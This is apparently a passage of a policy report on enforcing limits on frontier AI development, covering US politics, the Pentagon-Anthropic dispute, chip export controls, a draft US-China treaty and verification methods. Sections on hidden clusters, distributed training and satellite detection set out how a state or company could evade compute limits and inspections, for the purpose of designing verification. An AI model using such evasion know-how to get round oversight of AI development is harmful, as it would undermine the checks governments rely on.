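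The administration has also been more willing to act than its slogans suggest. In June it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared that people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. In September, the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The two governments then agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange advice on testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But none of these steps slows AI development, and Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

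When governments regulate technologies that their armed forces depend on, they often exempt the armed forces. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but not the Navy's, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes. A limit on superintelligence with the same exemption would not cover a secret military project, which may be what a government racing its rivals would most want to protect.

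### Companies that pay for influence

A company can privately fight rules that it publicly supports. Axios reported that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of doing this with mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states. One critic's accusation is thin evidence, and a company may sincerely want a single federal rule instead of separate state rules. But Congress had not passed a federal rule, so a developer that defeated a state's audit bill was left with no audit requirement.

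The evidence about campaign money is better. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Super PACs on its side of the debate want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from campaign finance records that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Bores, who was running for Congress. He lost in June (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*,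 2026).

What happened to Bores could deter legislators in other states from sponsoring audit bills. The industry can also easily afford this spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put donations by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million ahead of the midterms. That is about one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

Voters can still reject the candidates that super PACs favour. By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. The candidate they spent the most on in the general election lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Those candidates may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. Still,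 the spending made AI regulation more prominent, which Bores himself considered a benefit.

David Sacks, who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, worries about the opposite kind of capture. He thought Amodei's call for a slowdown seemed like "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by an early leader to hold back newer rivals. An expensive licence could hold them back. The rules OpenAI requested in September carry less of this risk, since a start-up would have to comply only once it reached the frontier.

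### Rules that do not last

President Trump revoked President Biden's order on reporting large training runs less than fifteen months after it was issued. Six months later, the Trump administration published a plan for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny.

Policy has changed just as much within the current administration. In 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a danger to national security, then discussed working with it on its Mythos model, then briefly banned two of the company's models. Trump called fears about AI a hoax, then signed a safety accord with six companies about two weeks later. A developer planning a two-year project could not have predicted from this what limits it would face.

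Federal politicians have also tried repeatedly to block state AI laws, which contain most of the American safety rules written for frontier developers. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

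Stan reported that the Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. That could be a good trade, given how small California's penalties are. States would get much less in return under the House draft, especially Illinois, whose law includes independent audits.

A statute would last longer than an executive order, because a president can revoke an order in a day but repealing a law takes both houses of Congress. The deadlock that has kept AI bills from passing would also help keep an AI law in force. Congress has kept the Price-Anderson Act since 1957, amending it several times. However, an administration that opposes a law can still refuse to bring cases or underfund the agency that enforces it.

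### Laws that arrive late

Lawmakers take much longer to produce an enforceable rule than developers take to produce a new model.

| Law | Proposed | Enforceable | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| **California, SB 53** | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

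OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later. At that pace, the European law took almost five model generations and California's took about one. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3, and the proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them later. The three-year ban on state laws in the House draft would last nearly three generations.

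These figures probably understate the problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and generations will come faster if AI does more of the research. Even after a law passes, officials still have to investigate a breach and defend the penalty in court.

Governments can move quickly when they already have the power they need. American aviation law was designed for emergencies, so the Federal Aviation Administration could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, without waiting for Congress. When the White House banned Anthropic's models in June, it used export control law because, as Garekar points out, the United States had no safety laws specific to AI.

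Congress could do the same for AI by going through the slow process of passing a statute once. The statute could let an agency stop a dangerous training run immediately and give the developer a prompt hearing afterwards. Acting quickly without such a hearing can be dangerous, as happened to Anthropic in February.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that can restrain a developer can also press that developer to loosen the limits it has set for itself. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon tried to do this to Anthropic.

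American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

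On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting order, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and several cut off access the same day. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the changeover. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Anthropic puts its losses from the Pentagon's designation in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*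 (2026).

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. She found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

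A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

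The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected officials and their appointees should decide how a democracy's armed forces fight, and that a supplier with a veto takes over part of that decision. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but objected to a punishment that went much further than that.

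Anthropic kept both of its restrictions, so the pressure on it failed. But Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic lost its work there. A government does not need to make a careful developer drop its limits if it can buy from a more compliant one. Hegseth's January strategy also requires "any lawful use" terms in all the department's AI contracts, so a developer that wants military business has a reason to drop its limits before anyone threatens it.

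The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, not about Anthropic's promise to pause training, which the company withdrew on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. But the government could use the same threats against a limit on training. A president who believes that whoever wins in AI wins overall could call a developer that stops training a danger to national security.

The government did all this without a law on AI safety. If Congress refused to create a regulator for fear of abuse, officials would keep the powers they used against Anthropic and still lack a clear power to demand more caution. Congress could instead allow officials to delay or block a model but forbid them to make a developer remove a safeguard. Developers would still depend on the courts to enforce that restriction, and judges are cautious about overruling the military in wartime. In April, the appeals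 court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Could a ban make governments too powerful?

Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but he also fears what governments could do with AI. In a January essay quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for a hard line against abuses within democracies. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. A government that controlled the most capable AI might need far fewer of them. If only a few governments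 controlled it, their citizens and every other country could be powerless against them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to ban superintelligence, argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that restricting one research programme would matter a great deal to the AI industry but would be "a drop in the bucket" compared with everything else states already regulate. They also think a ban would not have to intrude much on ordinary people, because cutting-edge AI currently takes huge quantities of specialised chips and electricity. The treaties they propose would also bar governments from building superintelligence.

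The best answer offered is a rule against governments building superintelligence, but that rule applies only under a ban. Under a licensing system, a few developers would still have very powerful models, and officials would have leverage over each of them. Hegseth tried to use that kind of leverage against Anthropic. A joint project run by major governments, one of the options OpenAI once suggested, would concentrate power further.

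Yudkowsky and Soares's reply also depends on acting soon. They accept that in ten years people may do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop, if chips and algorithms keep improving. Policing laptops would require the kind of surveillance that their critics fear. To avoid that, they would limit progress in chips and algorithms too, but then governments would be restricting much more than a single research programme.

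### Which failures do companies share?

Companies also want to race, though more for profit and market share than for national security. They already run and fund the industry body, so they don't need to capture it. A public regulator at least starts out independent, and voters can punish politicians who let it become too friendly with the industry. Companies can also change their policies more easily than legislatures can change laws, as Anthropic did when it revised its scaling policy over nine versions without needing approval from Congress.

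Companies can halt their own work much faster than any outside regulator is likely to. That speed helps only if the company has noticed the danger and wants to stop.

Other failures are specific to governments. A government can have an army that wants the newest models within 30 days. Congress can cancel a state's safety law, while companies can only lobby for that. A private customer that dislikes a developer's limits can take its business elsewhere, but a government can also order other companies to do the same or threaten the developer with criminal charges.

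## Can anyone enforce a limit across borders?

The American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, but it had no authority to make the Chinese company Moonshot wait. In July, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it described as approaching Fable's performance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

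A strict national rule might also drive developers abroad. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, points out in *Regulating AI Development* that banks put up with supervisors because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could relocate, spread its work over several countries or publish its models. Koonin is probably right about small research teams, but a frontier developer would find it much harder to leave because it depends on enormous data centres, and American export law applies to the chips inside them even when they are abroad.

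Foreign rivals are a bigger problem than companies that move abroad to escape a limit. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. A pact among American companies would bind even fewer developers. This is one reason OpenAI has called for an international body.

### Chips as leverage

A government can constrain a foreign developer by controlling its access to hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries, so on 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing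 restrictions through data centres in third countries.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies that are based in China or Chinese-owned. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, which equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at 15,840 units each. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

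The United States can do this because very few companies make the necessary equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These suppliers could cut off a reckless developer on their own, and a cloud provider could close the developer's account, but they would lose revenue. In practice, governments have had to make them do it. The November rule requires data centres to find out who ultimately owns their customers, and chip factories must look into the companies whose designs they make.

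Export controls slow China without limiting American developers, so they handicap a rival more than they limit superintelligence. They also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, while trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States will have this leverage for years, but probably not for the decades that a halt might require.

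### A draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would use the same bottleneck to restrain everyone, including the United States.

**Parties.** The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. Other states that joined would get security and access to permitted AI, and those that refused could face sanctions. Only members could own AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

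**Training.** The agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models at 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause a run that produced worrying behaviour, and could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

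Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their chips, with serial numbers where available. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, they would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

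The research restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

Breaches would first go through a dispute process, to avoid unnecessary escalation. Members could then turn to diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and finally to any other means they had of disrupting the forbidden project.

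Requiring consensus reassures both powers that neither can use the council against the other, but it could also protect a power that cheats. Because the council's tasks include approving challenge inspections, negotiators would have to make sure that neither power could veto an inspection of its own data centres.

### What the thresholds mean in practice

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Sixteen chips then perform

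16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A small unregistered cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate about one week for 10²², assuming the chips run at full speed. Either way, its owner would need years to break the main training limit.

A larger secret site would be much more dangerous. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the limit at 40% use, and how easily Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find the site. It also includes a higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, which two of the other proposals they compare would set.

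| H100-class chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Can outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16** | 5 years | 5,000 years | Very unlikely |
| **1,000** | 29 days | 79 years | Difficult |
| **10,000** | 3 days | 8 years | Mostly, unless someone hides it |
| **100,000** | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |

A cheat could therefore exceed the stricter limit within a month at a site that a satellite analyst would probably overlook. Exceeding the looser limit within a year would require a site large enough to be hard to conceal. But the looser limit would also allow models trained with 1,000 times as much computation, and nobody knows how much is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose the stricter limit to leave a margin for error, so a hidden run just above 10²⁴ FLOP would break their agreement without necessarily producing anything close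 to superintelligence.

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest to count. Inspectors could follow each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, governments could stop supplying it with equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since nobody could build a factory for frontier AI chips in secret.

Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying each owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for a thousand secret sites of 1,000 chips each.

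Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres of only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites and in public sources. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than a program using public images, but for small sites they would depend mainly on sales records and informants.

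### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether someone is using them to train a forbidden model or only to run an existing one. Some methods for telling the difference are ready now, and others are still being researched.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates several ways of checking where chips are and who uses them. It rates physical inspections as established but invasive. A newer method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal, so they can't make the chip seem closer than it is.

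*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that goes into and out of a cluster, so that each side has evidence of how the other used its chips. This would help countries that do not trust each other's hardware, but it cannot detect undeclared chips.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors on site** | Which chips are there and whether they are switched on | Ready |
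| **Video tours directed by an auditor** | Which chips are there | Mostly ready |
| **Reply times** | Roughly where a chip is | New |
| **Recorded network traffic** | Evidence of what a declared cluster did | Research |
| **Repeating part of a declared training run** | Whether the developer described it honestly | Research |
| **Controls built into chips** | Whether a chip is doing permitted work | Two to five years for a version that could resist a capable state |

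The estimate for built-in controls comes from a 2024 study cited by Scher and colleagues. They had seen little progress since then, so they would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. If the inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. A complete halt would cost far more than one that allowed most AI work to continue, but it would be easier to verify, because checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing.

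Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using AI to scan every request people make to models on monitored chips, and inspecting training data for signs of forbidden methods. These checks would make cheating harder, because researchers would have to avoid the large monitored clusters they would want to use. But the checks could not stop researchers from developing a better algorithm at a secret data centre and using it there. Scanning requests would also seriously invade people's privacy.

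### How a limit could wear out

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model with about 10²² FLOP after just over four years. Sixteen unregistered chips could do that much computation in 18 days. Sudden improvements would be even more dangerous. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. The agreement would therefore not last long without restrictions on research, although these are its least enforceable part.

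A cheat could also spread its chips over many places. Sixty clusters of 16 chips would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. With fast enough connections, they could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. The agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are far apart, so this would be illegal. But inspectors would have to discover that 60 ordinary-looking offices were working on the same model. Slow connections make such training less efficient today, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect newer methods to reduce that disadvantage.

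Open-weight models are another obstacle. Moonshot planned to publish all 2.8 trillion parameters of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Scher and colleagues accept that they could not stop people from using such models, so they would restrict only further training. Their limit on further training is 10²³ operations, which sixteen chips would take about six months to reach. If someone published a model that was dangerous without further training, governments would have to monitor the chips that run models as well as those that train them. A limit therefore has to take effect before anyone publishes such a model.

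Kimi K3 also shows that chips still matter. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it did not have enough computing power to serve them. Publishing the model lets companies elsewhere run it on their own chips, which partly makes up for Moonshot's shortage and makes American restrictions on renting chips less effective.

### Koonin's case against a treaty

Koonin doubts that any treaty could hold back AI development, for three reasons.

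He thinks verification would fail. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, which inspectors can visit and satellites can see. AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds, and the methods are public. Data centres also do ordinary work, so from the outside, training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented chips looks the same as forecasting the weather. Even biological weapons leave more traces, because companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

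He also expects countries to cheat once compliance becomes expensive, as many have with climate agreements. They would have even more to gain from cheating on an AI treaty, because leading in AI brings military power. He thinks a treaty would restrain the wrong side, since democracies would comply openly while secretive states could do as they pleased. Finally, he argues that few people miss nuclear weapons, but voters would not tolerate a long halt to AI because it would deprive them of better medicine and higher incomes.

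Scher and colleagues reply to the first point that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. These come from a handful of factories, so inspectors can count them. This is a good answer for now. Koonin's weather comparison holds for someone watching from outside, but a cloud company knows its customer, and an inspector in the building can read the code. His argument about the future is stronger, since better algorithms would eventually allow people to train dangerous models with far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might not survive such progress, which is why they want it soon.

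Under these proposals, each country would use its own inspectors and intelligence agencies to check on secretive states instead of trusting their promises. But inspectors from a rival country might steal secrets, and *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

The disagreement about self-interest depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Koonin treats AI mainly as a source of power, and a government that agrees with him will cheat if it can, while one that shares Scher and colleagues' fear of losing control would gain nothing by cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they hope leaders will change their minds as they learn more. That hope is the weakest part of their case, because good inspections cannot make a government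 want a treaty.

Koonin would settle for narrower agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Countries would give up few legitimate uses of AI under these bans, so more of them might comply. But none of the bans would stop anyone from building superintelligence. In a separate Hoover paper that Koonin mentions, the historian Niall Ferguson draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War and recommends arms control between the United States and China.

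### What nuclear inspectors saw and missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, check the measurements against the country's records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The inspectors are good at noticing when declared material goes missing.

Inspectors have been much worse at finding what countries did not declare. In the 1980s, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared uranium accounted for. At the same time, Iraq was secretly working on enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then gained broader powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that accept them. A chip register would have the same weakness, since it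 would show what happened to registered chips but little about any others.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency caught North Korea in 1992, when their samples did not match its account of how much plutonium it had produced. North Korea refused to let them inspect two suspicious sites, and the agency reported the country to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons. Libya, by contrast, agreed to give up its secret programme in 2003 after negotiating with the United States and Britain.

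The agency cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a penalty. Some states have acted on their own, using force against weaker ones. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

That model could work against a small country that tried to build superintelligence in defiance of the United States and China. It would not work against either of those two, because no one is strong enough to punish them except each other. A better comparison for them is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty and penalized it by withdrawing in 2019, which left the United States free to build the missiles too.

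A country that learned of a secret missile could retaliate in this way over several years. If a secret AI project led to rapid recursive self-improvement, a rival country might have only months or weeks to respond.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, proposed a form of deterrence that requires no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a country would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance. It might secretly corrupt a training run and, if that failed, attack data centres or power plants. Knowing this, neither country would attempt to gain such dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

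The threat of sabotage could deter cheating even if the potential gain were enormous, because sabotage, unlike a fine, removes that gain. It could also restrain a great power that no court or council could punish.

But the threat works only if each country can tell when the other has gone too far. A country would not attack over an ordinary product, and the most important progress might be in algorithms, which satellites cannot see. It might wait until the superintelligence already existed, or attack too early and start a war with a nuclear power over a harmless training run. Fear of sabotage would also encourage both countries to hide their chips or put them underground, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

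A treaty could reduce some of these dangers. Inspectors could prevent attacks based on false suspicions, and a register would show a country which data centres it would need to disable if its rival broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage of gathering chips in known places, but military planners on both sides may see it as a reason not to sign.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

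The United States and China are talking about AI, but not about slowing it down. Besides the channel for reporting serious incidents, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. An incident like the break-in at Hugging Face might qualify, or it might seem too minor or too embarrassing to report.

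The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position sounds closer to what a treaty would need, but China is behind the United States in AI, so it has more to gain from an American slowdown. Xi has not had to show whether he would admit American inspectors to Chinese data centres.

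Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Koonin recommends this kind of narrow agreement, but it would be very hard to verify, because software that needs a human's approval can look the same as software that does not. The agreement also does not limit how capable AI may become. The new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the two presidents met.

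These talks could still be a first step. Scher and colleagues would introduce the agreement they propose in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a working incident channel would fit the first stage. If the planned exchange on testing methods led American and Chinese experts to agree on how to recognise a dangerous model, they would have part of what they need to define a breach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle a tariff truce.

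## Would a mixed arrangement enforce better than either alone?

Even with a treaty, the United States and China would each have to control their own developers. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, but only a government can force an unwilling developer to stop. Several proposals try to combine developers' knowledge with the government's power.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a deficit on each side. Governments have a technical deficit because they struggle to turn a goal like safety into requirements that engineers can test. Companies can write such requirements, but leaving the task to them creates a democratic deficit, because nobody accountable to voters then decides how much risk the public should accept.

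### Company rules with public enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a mixed arrangement called enforced self-regulation. Each company must write its own rules, which a public authority must ratify. The company enforces the rules on itself, and the state steps in if the company fails to. California's SB 53 is close to this model. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, but no official has to approve a framework first.

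Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to have a pyramid of increasingly severe sanctions, with the most severe at the top because regulators should use them least. A regulator starts with persuasion and warnings, then moves up to civil penalties. At the top are criminal penalties or the loss of a licence, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2020). The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates.

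A regulator needs intermediate penalties as well as the power to close a company. If closure were its only sanction, it would be unlikely to use it over a late report, and developers could safely ignore small rules. But the power to close a company also makes milder measures work. Ayres and Braithwaite expect regulators to "speak more softly when they are perceived as carrying big sticks". Nuclear plant managers listened to their industry's own inspectors partly because a federal agency could close their plants.

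Suppose a developer would gain $2 billion by skipping three months of safety tests. A warning would cost it nothing, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million would barely reduce the gain. An order suspending the model would take away most of the gain, but California's sanctions stop well short of suspension.

The ladder suits companies that a regulator deals with repeatedly, but it is less suited to a breach that a developer needs to commit only once, such as a training run that leads to superintelligence. The regulator would have to start near the top for such a breach.

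Close cooperation also makes it easier for companies to capture their regulator. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving citizen groups a formal role, including access to the regulator's information. This would be harder in AI than in most industries, because some of that information could help people steal or misuse a model.

### A supervised industry body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body for frontier AI.

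FINRA is much more powerful than the industry groups that AI developers have formed so far. Brokerage firms must join it to trade securities, and more than 3,000 belong. It writes binding rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry.

FINRA's members fund it through fees. Its budget is $1.3 billion, about 130 times that of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. If a dozen AI developers funded a body of that size, each would pay an average of about $108 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about 14 hours. Unlike federal agencies, the body could also pay market salaries.

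Under Thomas's plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, would become the regulator. Congress would require every developer above certain thresholds, such as computing power or research spending, to join the Forum, and would create an agency to supervise it. Each member would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. The agency would have the final say over rules and punishments.

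The body could change its rules faster than Congress can change a law. Minor changes at FINRA take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. At that speed, an AI body could have revised its tests several times in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The law could also protect members from antitrust claims when they agree on safety standards.

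The agency has the final say partly because American courts limit, on constitutional grounds, how much government power Congress can give to a private body. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might likewise have to wait for its agency's review before imposing its most severe penalty. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether such a body would be constitutional.

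### Licensed private regulators

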